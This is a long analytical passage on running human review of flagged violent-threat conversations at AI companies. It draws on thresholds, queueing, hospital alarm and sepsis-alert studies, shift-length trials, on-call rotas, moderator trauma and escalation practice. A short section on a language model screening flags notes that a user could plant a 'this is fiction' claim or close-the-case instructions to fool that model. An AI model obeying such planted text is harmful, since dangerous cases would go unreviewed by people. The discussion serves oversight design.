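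The right threshold depends on what action the flag triggers. If acting on a dangerous case prevents a harm of size *B*, and acting on a harmless one does damage of size *C*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a company judges a missed attack to be 10,000 times worse than six wasted minutes of review, it should read any conversation with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If the same company judges a missed attack to be only 20 times worse than sending armed police to a harmless person, it should not call the police when the probability is below about 5%. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but the gap between them means a company needs several thresholds for one classifier.

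Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a milder response that OpenAI plans to add. ChatGPT would automatically end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and might pause the account if this happens several times. Wrongly ending a chat is an annoyance, so software can reasonably do it on much weaker suspicion than would justify calling the police.

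### Why a queue needs slack

The 101 hours are a daily average, and a company that hires for the average will answer late. If flags arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in reviews of varying length, queueing theory gives the average wait as the review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average six minutes, flags wait an average of 6 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 24 minutes at 80%, 54 minutes at 90% and nearly two hours at 95%. The wait climbs so steeply because a reviewer's idle time at 3 a.m. can't be used at 9 p.m., while flags that arrive during a rush wait until someone reviews them.

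Sharing one queue among several reviewers shortens the wait. In the invented company, an average of 42 flags arrive each hour, and five reviewers can together read 50 an hour. Even if flags bunch up only by chance, they wait about 5 minutes on average, and about 9% wait longer than 15 minutes.

If flags arrive 50% faster than average for four hours in the evening, 63 come in each hour and the queue grows by 13 an hour. By the end of the rush, 52 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour for review. Clearing the backlog takes more than four hours after that. A company with a 15-minute limit on waiting times would exceed it for about six hours that day, though a manager looking at the daily totals would see five reviewers with time to spare.

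After a mass shooting makes the news, many people will talk about it, so false alarms will probably surge just when a company is most worried about imitators.

When the queue is long, it is better to keep the threshold fixed and read the highest-scoring flags first, with an upper limit on how long any flag can wait. If the threshold rose with the queue, the same message would get a human reader on a Tuesday morning and none on a Saturday night, and nobody would know afterwards which messages had gone unread. Messages that set off the automatic triggers in the invented scorecard skip the queue. Sorting only protects people from dangers the software can already detect, and the flag for the dismissed warehouse worker, who never named a target, would be near the back.

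### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

The calculations so far assume that reviewers read the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. Alarm fatigue in hospitals gives reason to doubt this. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco teaching hospital for 31 days, covering all 461 patients treated there. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

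Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8% were false. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so the positive predictive value was about 11%. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one. An AI company would probably find similar differences between its categories of flag. If so, it could let some categories page a person directly but should never allow this for others.

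A single patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged. The signal was weak in most of that patient's electrodes, and the software repeatedly reported that the heart had slowed or stopped, although one electrode showed a usable signal. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the settings for a known heart condition. A novelist whose fiction repeatedly triggers flags can burden a review team in the same way. Grouping flags by account, and letting a reviewer mark a harmless pattern as already explained, would remove a lot of repeat work. The mark would need an expiry date because the user could later become dangerous.

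Many correct alarms were useless too. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the rhythm, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. Similarly, staff can receive a correct flag that a user threatened someone and have nothing they should do about it.

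The evidence that false alarms cause missed emergencies is weaker than the amount written about it suggests. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They describe a death in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working hours responding to alarms. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms drives fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it.

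We can still work out how much fatigue would matter. In the table above, the 0.001% setting catches 7.7 dangerous conversations, and a fresh reviewer who recognises 90% of them passes on 6.9. The looser 0.01% setting catches 9 but gives reviewers ten times as many flags. If the extra load meant that reviewers recognised fewer than 77% of the dangerous conversations they saw, they would pass on fewer under the looser setting than under the stricter one.

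Nurses hear alarms while doing other work, but reviewing flags is a reviewer's whole job, so reviewers are unlikely to stop noticing flags and more likely to dismiss them by habit. At a positive predictive value of 0.9%, fewer than one flag in 100 is a real case, so a reviewer who closed every flag unread would be right about 99% of the time. A company that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would not detect this.

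### Two versions of a sepsis alert

A well-documented example of a widely used alert that performed badly is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sold the model to hundreds of American hospitals. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays.

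The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of its alerts (843) were correct. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to review about 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment was late.

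An AI company has an advantage on that last point because its users, unlike hospital patients, don't already have a doctor watching them, so a correct flag will more often provide new information. It has a large disadvantage on false alarms. The sepsis model wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis, and a classifier with that error rate would produce 1.7 million false flags a day at the invented company.

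Epic disputed the result, arguing that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which they considered imprecise. Safety teams will face the same problem, because a classifier's score will depend on whether "truly dangerous" means that the police laid a charge or that an expert reading the log was alarmed.

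The second version of Epic's sepsis model performs better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems after each had tuned the model to its own past patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and 13% to 26% of the patients who crossed it went on to develop sepsis.

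Those percentages count each visit once, but the software scores each patient repeatedly. Of the individual scores above the threshold, only 2% to 4% came within four hours of sepsis. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 such scores to find one case. An AI company can make the same classifier look six times better by reporting its accuracy per account instead of per message, so it needs to state which measure it used with any published figure. Wong and colleagues also tried suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

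The sepsis score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one hospital and 37 at another. Using one hospital's threshold at the other would have caused far too many alerts or missed far more patients. Companies run the same misuse classifier across many languages, countries and products, and a threshold tuned on American English chat may be badly wrong for Portuguese or for a coding tool. Although it is tedious, the sepsis results suggest that companies need to check the threshold separately for each language, country and product.

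### Nurses who screen the alerts first

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, tried to protect its ward staff by not showing them alerts about patients at risk of deteriorating. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes software that scores each patient's risk hourly. When the chance of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%, the software alerts specially trained nurses working remotely. They read the patient's chart and, if concerned, contact the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who examines the patient and calls the physician. The remote nurses then check that the staff follow through.

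Setting the threshold at 8% amounts to judging that missing a deteriorating patient is about 11 or 12 times worse than an unnecessary review, even if no one at Kaiser thought of it that way. The software produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detected 49% of cases. Kaiser accepted missing the rest so that nurses could properly handle the alerts they got.

Nineteen hospitals adopted the system in turn between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold after the system was in place with 28,462 in which a patient would have reached it before then. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

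The effect is large, but the study was not randomised. Kaiser chose most hospitals' place in the rollout for practical reasons, and most of the researchers worked for Kaiser. They looked for changes in care that could explain the improvement, such as more frequent measurements or different treatments, and found no consistent ones, but they could not rule out a general change in hospital culture. An earlier randomised trial of automated alerts, which Escobar cites, found shorter stays but no difference in deaths. Escobar also reports that when another group automated the older national warning score and showed the alerts to ward nurses, the nurses largely ignored them.

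Even if the benefit is real, the study compared the whole programme with no programme, so it can't show what the remote nurses added. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) credits the workflow and cooperation between staff as well as the software.

A screening layer should transfer fairly well to AI companies, since a remote nurse reading a chart does much the same work as a flag reviewer reading a log. AI companies may not have as much time, though. Kaiser's alerts give about 12 hours' warning and don't require an immediate response, so a screener's delay does little harm. A user on his way to an attack leaves no time for screening, which is why the scorecard's automatic triggers bypass the screener.

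### A language model as the first reader

A language model could do the remote nurses' job by reading every flagged conversation before a person does. OpenAI already uses larger reasoning models for detection.

Suppose the invented company adds a second model to check the classifier's flags, and it forwards 95% of the dangerous conversations to human reviewers and dismisses 90% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,009 daily flags, about 109 would reach reviewers, including 8.6 of the 9 true ones, and human review would fall from 101 hours a day to 11. Raising the classifier's threshold to the 0.001% setting would save the same amount of time but leave only 7.7 true flags, so adding the second model is better.

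That result depends on the model having information that the classifier lacked, such as the user's earlier conversations or the setting of the story. If it only rereads the same message, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and multiplying the two sets of error rates will give a much too optimistic figure. A dangerous user who suspects that a model screens flagged chats can also add a line claiming that everything is fiction, or instructions to close the case. Human reviewers can fall for the fiction claim too, but a team's mistakes will vary, while one model may make the same mistake in every case it reads.

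A cautious company would begin by having the model sort the queue while people still read every flag, and compare the model's judgments with theirs. After that, it could let the model dismiss cases and have people check a sample. In the example, the model dismisses 900 cases a day, and about once every two days it wrongly dismisses a dangerous conversation. Reviewers checking 50 random dismissals a day would find one of these errors roughly every 40 days, so it would take most of a year to learn whether the 95% figure was correct.

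### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

There are few public figures on how many cases reach the police, and OpenAI's have changed sharply. In May 2026 Georgia Wells of the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms internally over failures to alert the police about users who described plans for violence. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' short summary of the article, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Staff at a meeting pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

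On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, at least 26 times the top of the earlier range. Some of the increase must come from the looser criteria that OpenAI described to the Canadian government in February. The rest could come from more users, better detection, more violence or a different way of counting. The earlier figure came from a leak and the later one from a company announcement, so they may not measure the same thing.

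Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the announcement leaves out, including the countries involved, how many referrals led to arrests, and the number of users or conversations they came from. Without a denominator and outcomes, the count is compatible with almost any level of performance. For example, two hypothetical companies could each refer 200 people. The first has 2,000 dangerous users and refers 180 of them, so 90% of its referrals are correct, but it misses 91% of its dangerous users. The second has 22 dangerous users and refers 20 of them along with 180 harmless people, so it misses only two dangerous users, but 90% of its referrals are false alarms.

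OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. Rijo describes one, about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, which puts the arrest around 20 June, so the case can't be one of the 200 referrals the company was announcing.

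OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It has committed to include "relevant data" but has not said which data. The most useful would be the number of flags, how many of them a person read, and what the police concluded about each referral. Readers could use these to estimate the positive predictive value at each stage, but not the sensitivity, which also requires an estimate of how many dangerous users nobody flagged.

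## Staffing the rota and limiting fatigue

Threats arrive at every hour, so an AI company has to decide who will read them at 3 a.m. That person will either be working a night shift or have just been woken by a page, and researchers have measured how much worse people think in both states.

### What sleep loss and sudden waking do

In a 1971 study, interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) made almost twice as many errors reading heart traces after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) cites this study and simulator studies in which trainee surgeons made up to twice as many technical errors after working overnight. Reading heart traces is more like reviewing flags than surgery is, because it also involves looking for something rare in mostly harmless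 material.

Shorter stretches of work also carry some risk. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review in which accident risk was twice as high after about 12 hours of work as after 8. That review covered many industries, and its accident figures may not apply to errors such as misreading a message.

People who have just woken are slow and inaccurate for a while, an effect known as sleep inertia. CU Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation* describes an experiment from 2006 in which nine rested volunteers added pairs of two-digit numbers after waking, and then stayed up all night and kept taking the test. A news story reposted on a blog, *sleep inertia may be more debilitating* (eric5844, 2006), gives the average scores out of 28:

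| When the volunteers took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| On waking | 17 |
| 20 minutes later | 23 |
| 4 hours later | 25 |
| After a night without sleep | 21 |

Volunteers in one study did worse on a test just after waking from eight hours of sleep than after a whole night awake. According to CU Boulder, the worst effects came in the first three minutes and had generally gone within ten, though traces often lasted up to two hours. The volunteers were healthy and had practised the test hundreds of times. An investigator woken by a page would probably do worse, because sleep inertia, the impairment that follows waking, is more severe after sleep loss, on waking from deep sleep, and between about 3 and 5 a.m. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023) describe these factors in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*.

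Judging whether a threat is serious is very different from doing sums, but *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* also lists studies that found impaired vigilance, logical reasoning and decision making. It puts the usual duration of the impairment at 15 to 30 minutes. A brain-imaging study described in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* suggests a reason. The areas that restore consciousness recovered almost at once, while areas at the front of the brain that handle complex thought took up to 15 minutes. People can therefore feel awake before they can reason well, and Kovac and colleagues report that they judge their own impairment poorly.

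*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports an experiment in which waking people at night did not worsen anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. This is mildly reassuring for a reviewer whose first sight of a case is a classifier's score. But the same paper cites a simulated crisis in which junior officers woken early in the morning made markedly worse decisions than a control group that had woken normally.

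Kovac and colleagues cite studies that found people on call slept less even on nights when nobody called, so counting pages alone will understate the burden on staff.

### Trials of doctors' working hours

In a 2004 study, Landrigan and colleagues tested whether shorter shifts prevent mistakes. They randomly assigned interns in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital to one of two schedules. The traditional schedule had 77 to 81 scheduled hours a week and shifts of up to 34 hours. The other had 60 to 63 scheduled hours a week and shifts of up to about 16 hours. Physicians observed the interns day and night, and two other physicians rated each suspected error without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

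Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the shorter one (136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days). Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule to 3.3 on the shorter one. The number of patients who suffered preventable harm did not differ significantly, but the study was far too small to detect a difference.

Two larger trials tested the reverse, whether hospitals could safely give residents (doctors in specialist training) more flexible hours. Both were non-inferiority trials, designed to check that the flexible rules were not worse than the standard ones by more than a set margin. FIRST (2016) assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to the standard limits or to rules with no maximum shift length and no minimum time off between shifts. Death or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations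 under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. iCOMPARE (2019) made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes. Deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones, and the difference between these changes was within the margin of one percentage point.

These results are weaker evidence for long shifts than they look. Both trials kept a cap of 80 hours a week. Lark, Airhart and colleagues report in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements* that residents in FIRST used the extra flexibility only once or twice a month, so the two groups may have worked fairly similar hours. Deaths are also a blunt measure of one tired doctor's performance, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many mistakes before they become fatal. At an AI company, few people may look at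 a case after a reviewer dismisses it, so error counts are more relevant.

A later trial did count errors and found the opposite. In ROSTERS, six children's intensive care units spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). On the shorter shifts, residents slept nearly four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the longer shifts.

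The researchers think workload is the most likely explanation. In the 2004 trial, the hospital added a fourth intern to cover the shorter shifts. At the ROSTERS hospitals, most residents had to take on more patients, and the average per resident rose by almost a third.

| | Boston trial, 2004 | ROSTERS, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, long shifts (per 1,000 patient-days) | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors, short shifts (per 1,000 patient-days) | 100.1 | 97.1 |
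| Staffing for short shifts | Fourth intern added | 8.8 patients per resident instead of 6.7 |
| Handoffs | More | More |

Errors rose at the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients, and fell at the one where they had the fewest. The statistical adjustment for workload is much less reliable, because the result depends on how the researchers entered workload into the model. Shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%, cut them by 26% or raise them by 32%. The researchers rightly call the workload finding exploratory.

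Shorter shifts also mean more handoffs, and information can get lost in each one. Landrigan and colleagues doubt that this explains the ROSTERS result, since handoffs increased at all six hospitals but errors rose at only three. In the 2004 study, interns had a written template and an hour's overlap for passing on their patients, which may have made handoffs safer.

Researchers still disagree about long shifts, and people on each side have co-written some of the reviews. Lark and colleagues (2025), including a leader of FIRST, found reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week does harm, but no settled answer on shifts over 24 hours. The American accrediting body for residency programmes commissioned their review. *Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Work Schedules on Patient Safety* (Weaver, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), which Landrigan co-wrote, also describes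 the trials as conflicting. According to *Fatigue and Sleepiness of Clinicians Due to Hours of Service*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, hospitals found it easier to limit hours when they also trained staff in handoffs and hired more people.

Surveys have found larger effects. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* used 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 American interns. In months with five or more long shifts, their odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 7.5 times as high as in months with none. But the interns decided which errors fatigue had caused, and someone who has just worked five long shifts will readily blame fatigue.

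An AI company can create a 24-hour shift by accident if an investigator works a normal day, answers pages at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m., and is back at work at nine. Giving that person the morning off instead is sensible only if somebody else takes over the morning's cases.

Cutting hours without hiring can make flags wait much longer for review. Suppose a team has one reviewer on duty, who is busy 80% of the time, and the company cuts the hours it staffs by a sixth to reduce fatigue. With the same number of flags, the reviewer would then be busy 96% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, the average wait for a six-minute review would rise from 24 minutes to nearly two and a half hours.

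### Software companies' limits on being on call

Software engineers have organised night cover for years, and Google has published the most widely known rules. Google's *Being On-Call* describes how its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, divide the work:

- An engineer responds to a page within about 5 minutes for the most urgent systems and 30 minutes for less urgent ones.
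- Engineers spend no more than 25% of their time on call.
- An engineer handles at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and most shifts should have none.
- A team in one place needs at least eight people. If two offices share the work, each needs about six.

The rota needs at least eight people because two are on call each week, a primary and a secondary, and the 25% rule allows each person to be on call only one week in four. The limit of two incidents comes from Google's estimate that an average incident takes six hours, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up.

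The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Google does not explain how it measured the six hours, and it bases the 25% on how it wants engineers to spend their time. *Debugging SRE #2*, from the engineer alienchow's blog, complains that Google's book gives no data to justify a team of eight. In Google's podcast *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, the speaker describes the cap on incidents as part of Google's culture and not necessarily right for everyone. The limits are best treated as the considered practice of one company that has run hundreds of rotas.

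Google counts follow-up work as well as response time when it measures on-call workload, and a misuse team should do the same. A critical misuse report may take twenty minutes to contain and the rest of the day to investigate and document. An investigator who gets four in one night will do the follow-up badly or not at all.

Google also worries that engineers who are on call too rarely lose touch with the systems and discover gaps in their knowledge during an emergency, so it wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. A misuse team that pages someone twice a year would face the same problem and would have to get most of its practice from rehearsals. Google's *On-Call* gives three to nine months as the usual time before a new engineer is ready, so a company can't fix a thin rota in the month it notices the shortage.

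An investigator at an AI company seldom learns that a decision was wrong, unlike a Google engineer, who can often reverse a wrong decision and watch the system recover.

### Reading violent material all day

Staff can suffer psychological harm as well as fatigue. Content moderators, who check posts for social media companies, have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, including intrusive memories of what they saw, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes moderators who make decisions in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. It also cites a larger body of research on police and social workers, who suffer from exposure to other people's trauma too. It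 is hard to establish how many moderators become ill, because much of the evidence is self-reported and some consists of single cases, such as the patient in Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*.

Reviewers at an AI company mostly read text, and they see fewer cases than content moderators and spend longer on each. That is probably easier than watching videos of killings, but it also means reading weeks of one person's plans or despair. Reviewers who decide who gets help may also learn later that someone whose case they closed has killed people. Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens or how it affects them.

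The closest research concerns red-teamers, who try to make AI systems produce harmful material in order to find weaknesses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their work with content moderation and notes that confidentiality rules bind both groups. A reviewer under such rules can't talk at home about a bad day, so the company needs to provide counsellors who are allowed to hear the details. The paper also describes how moderators cope by growing numb, and why they need to balance numbness with normal emotional reactions. Numbness is a safety problem too, because a reviewer's worry about a case is one of the signals the protocol relies on.

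Researchers have tested several protections, mainly for images. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises the results:

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing images blurred or in shades of grey | Better mood, with no loss of accuracy |
| Letting moderators unblur parts of an image as needed | Less distress still |
| Turning video into cartoons | Moderators considered it effective against negative emotions |
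| Cute or relaxing pictures during breaks from hostile text | No benefit |

The last of these is the closest to an AI company's work, because the moderators were reading sexist, racist and threatening text. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) compared pictures of baby animals with pictures of beautiful landscapes. The researchers found that people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative experiences, and think this accumulation cancelled most of whatever good the pictures did. If they are right, limiting how long anyone does the job matters more than what they do in their breaks.

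*AURA* (2024) lists other measures researchers have studied, including muting audio, blocking out faces, playing Tetris straight after viewing, resilience training and psychotherapy. A company could use the visual measures for uploaded images, but they won't help with written threats. The approach in *HateBuffer*, which alters hateful text before a moderator sees it, would be risky here because the exact words of a threat are the evidence, and a softened version could hide the detail that makes it credible. Software could still warn reviewers about what a case contains and open it at the relevant passage, so they don't have to search through everything.

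### How many people fill one seat

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one awake person on duty at all times takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. This assumes they spend all their paid time on shift. The table adds time for everything else step by step, using invented allowances.

| Allowance | People per seat |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Eight weeks a year for holidays and sickness | 5.0 |
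| Four hours a week for training and discussing cases | 5.5 |
| Half an hour's overlap at each of three daily shift changes | 5.9 |
| One hour in eight away from the material, with cover | 6.7 |

A company that budgets only 4.2 people per seat will make up the shortfall in hours by cutting training, shift overlap and breaks, which make night cover safe.

The invented company in the previous section had five reviewers on duty at all times, which would take about 34 people. Once a language model screened its flags, it had only 11 hours of first review a day, but it would still need nearly seven people to keep one reviewer awake around the clock, and whoever was on duty would spend less than half the time reading flags. Small companies will find night cover expensive because their staffing depends on the number of hours in a week rather than the number of flags.

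Office hours of eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, cover 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a threat that arrives at a random time has about a three in four chance of falling outside them. Whatever caused the delay from Friday to Tuesday in the San Francisco case, a company with no weekend cover would have similar delays.

### Staffed nights, several offices or a pager

The seats described above can cover first review. The harder choice is how to provide the trained investigator who takes over urgent cases. The figures below are rough estimates based on the same invented allowances.

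| Arrangement | People needed | Time until a clear-headed investigator is on the case at 3 a.m. | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator awake all night | About 7 | Minutes | Night work, with the body clock at its lowest |
| Three offices, eight hours apart | About 7 by hours, about 12 in practice | Minutes | Handoffs between offices; different laws |
| Investigator woken at home | 8, who also do other work | 20 to 35 minutes | Broken sleep and poor judgement on waking |

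A night shift lets investigators start on a case at once, but they must work when the body wants to sleep, and long-term night work damages health. Google cites this harm as a reason to spread teams across time zones.

Three offices would each cover their own daytime, so nobody would work at night. The total hours don't change, and dividing the staff evenly gives just over two people in each office. One resignation and one case of flu would close an office, so four in each is a more realistic minimum. Every case that lasts more than eight hours would also pass to colleagues in another country, who may work under different privacy laws and know less about the police where the user lives. Two offices would need fewer transfers but longer shifts.

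Waking someone is the cheapest option, because on-call investigators do other useful work during the day. The 20 to 35 minutes in the table includes 5 minutes to answer the page and 15 to 30 for sleep inertia to pass. Waking people is tolerable if pages are rare. In the invented company, about 58 cases a day passed the second human reviewer. If one in ten of those met the criteria for a page, there would be about six pages a day, or three per 12-hour shift, which is above Google's limit. An average eight-hour night would bring two. If pages arrived at random, the person on call would sleep undisturbed about one night in seven. At that rate, the company would need an investigator on a paid night shift. If it received one night page a week, a pager would be reasonable.

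The best arrangement for a medium-sized company is probably a mixture of awake reviewers and on-call investigators. The person already awake to do the first review can read the user's history and write a short summary before waking the investigator. Kovac and colleagues recommend something similar for emergency services, staggering sleep so that one person is always awake to take on critical tasks. In a fire crew, for example, the person who was awake drives while the others wake up on the way. They acknowledge that few studies have tested whether such measures reduce accidents in real workplaces.

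### What a newly woken person should not decide alone

Kovac and colleagues suggest that people wait 30 minutes after waking before handling anything that isn't urgent, and that they double-check critical steps with a colleague or a checklist when they can't wait. In experiments, caffeine before a planned nap and bright light on waking both reduce sleep inertia. But caffeine doesn't help someone who can't predict when a page will come, and in a test at people's homes, the light improved alertness but worsened performance on a visual task. There is little evidence that cold air or brief exercise helps. For misuse cases, changing what the woken person may decide is more promising than trying to wake them faster.

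The riskiest decision is to close the case. Closing it lets the investigator go back to sleep, draws no complaints, and will usually be right, since most pages will be false alarms. A newly woken investigator should not close a paged case without the agreement of someone who has been awake for at least half an hour. If they do, the software should return the case to the queue for a fresh reader in the morning.

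The same applies to decisions that are hard to undo. A newly woken person should not decide alone to refer a user to the police, reject a colleague's recommendation to refer, restore a suspended account, or cut off a business's access key. When the threat is to other people, they can safely pause the account, save the records and wake somebody else, because a colleague can review each step during the day, but pausing is not a safe default in a suicide case.

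If an attack is already under way, the investigator has to act before they are fully awake, so the company needs short steps written in advance. The awake reviewer should stay on the phone and read each step back. The investigator should not have to work out at 3 a.m. which police force covers the user's town or what information the company may give it.

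## Deciding who may escalate and who may refuse

Ward staff in the MERIT trial often failed to call the emergency team even when a patient met the criteria. Later studies found the same problem in many other hospitals. These studies' findings on why staff don't call matter to any company that relies on its reviewers to escalate AI misuse.

### Why hospital staff do not call

Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff notice and report deterioration. Nine found that staff called late or not at all for 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria for a call. The delays ran from 15 minutes to 24 hours. At a Portuguese hospital, Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found this failure in 22.1% of 285 calls. The true rate was probably higher, because a sample of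 calls excludes patients for whom nobody ever called.

In the study with the 57% figure, 15% of patients with a late call died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. Patients whose calls came late may have been sicker or harder to diagnose, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

Difonzo's review includes several surveys that asked staff for their reasons:

- **Confidence.** In one study of missed calls, 51.8% happened because staff believed they had the situation under control. In another 14%, staff thought their own experience made a call unnecessary.
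- **Hierarchy.** About three-quarters of the nurses in a Canadian survey would alert the responsible doctor before calling the team. In another survey, 62% of nurses identified the doctor covering the ward as a barrier.
- **Fear of criticism.** In the Canadian survey, 15.4% of nurses gave this reason.

The surveys used different questions and respondents, so their percentages can't be ranked reliably, but they suggest that confidence is at least as big a problem as fear. Seniority doesn't prevent overconfidence, since doctors in one study called late in 29.2% of cases and nurses in 17.6%. A reviewer at an AI company can easily become too confident because they are right to dismiss nearly every flag.

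Hierarchy causes delay even when everybody behaves well. *Efficacy of a Rapid Response Team* describes one hospital's system before it had such a team. A nurse called the most junior doctor, who tried a treatment. If it failed, that doctor asked the next most senior one, and the cycle could repeat through several specialists. A company that passes a threat from reviewer to team leader to investigator to lawyer to executive has the same kind of hierarchy.

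### Letting anyone call

The usual remedy is to let any member of staff call the team without permission, and staff do use this right. *Vital Signs Predict Rapid-Response Team Activation Within Twelve Hours* reports that in one American hospital, nurses alone made 70.9% of the calls for patients who deteriorated within 12 hours of admission, and doctors alone made 12.7%. Staff concern was the recorded reason for only 2.7% of the calls, so letting staff call on worry alone does not seem to have overloaded the team.

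Many hospitals also promise not to punish staff for unnecessary calls. The reasoning is sound but the evidence is thin. In *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?*, Marshall, Kitto and colleagues (2011) argue that ward staff will be reluctant to call again if the response team criticizes them, but their paper is a study plan and does not test this. They also point out that written criteria let a junior nurse ask for help without first working out what is wrong. An AI company's reviewers need the same freedom to escalate a threat before they know whether it is real. A company that scores reviewers on how many of their escalations prove unnecessary will take that freedom away, even if its policy promises not to punish them.

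Practice may also reduce late calls. At one hospital in Difonzo's review, calls came late for 40.3% of patients when the team was new and for 22% five years later, though other things at the hospital will have changed in that time.

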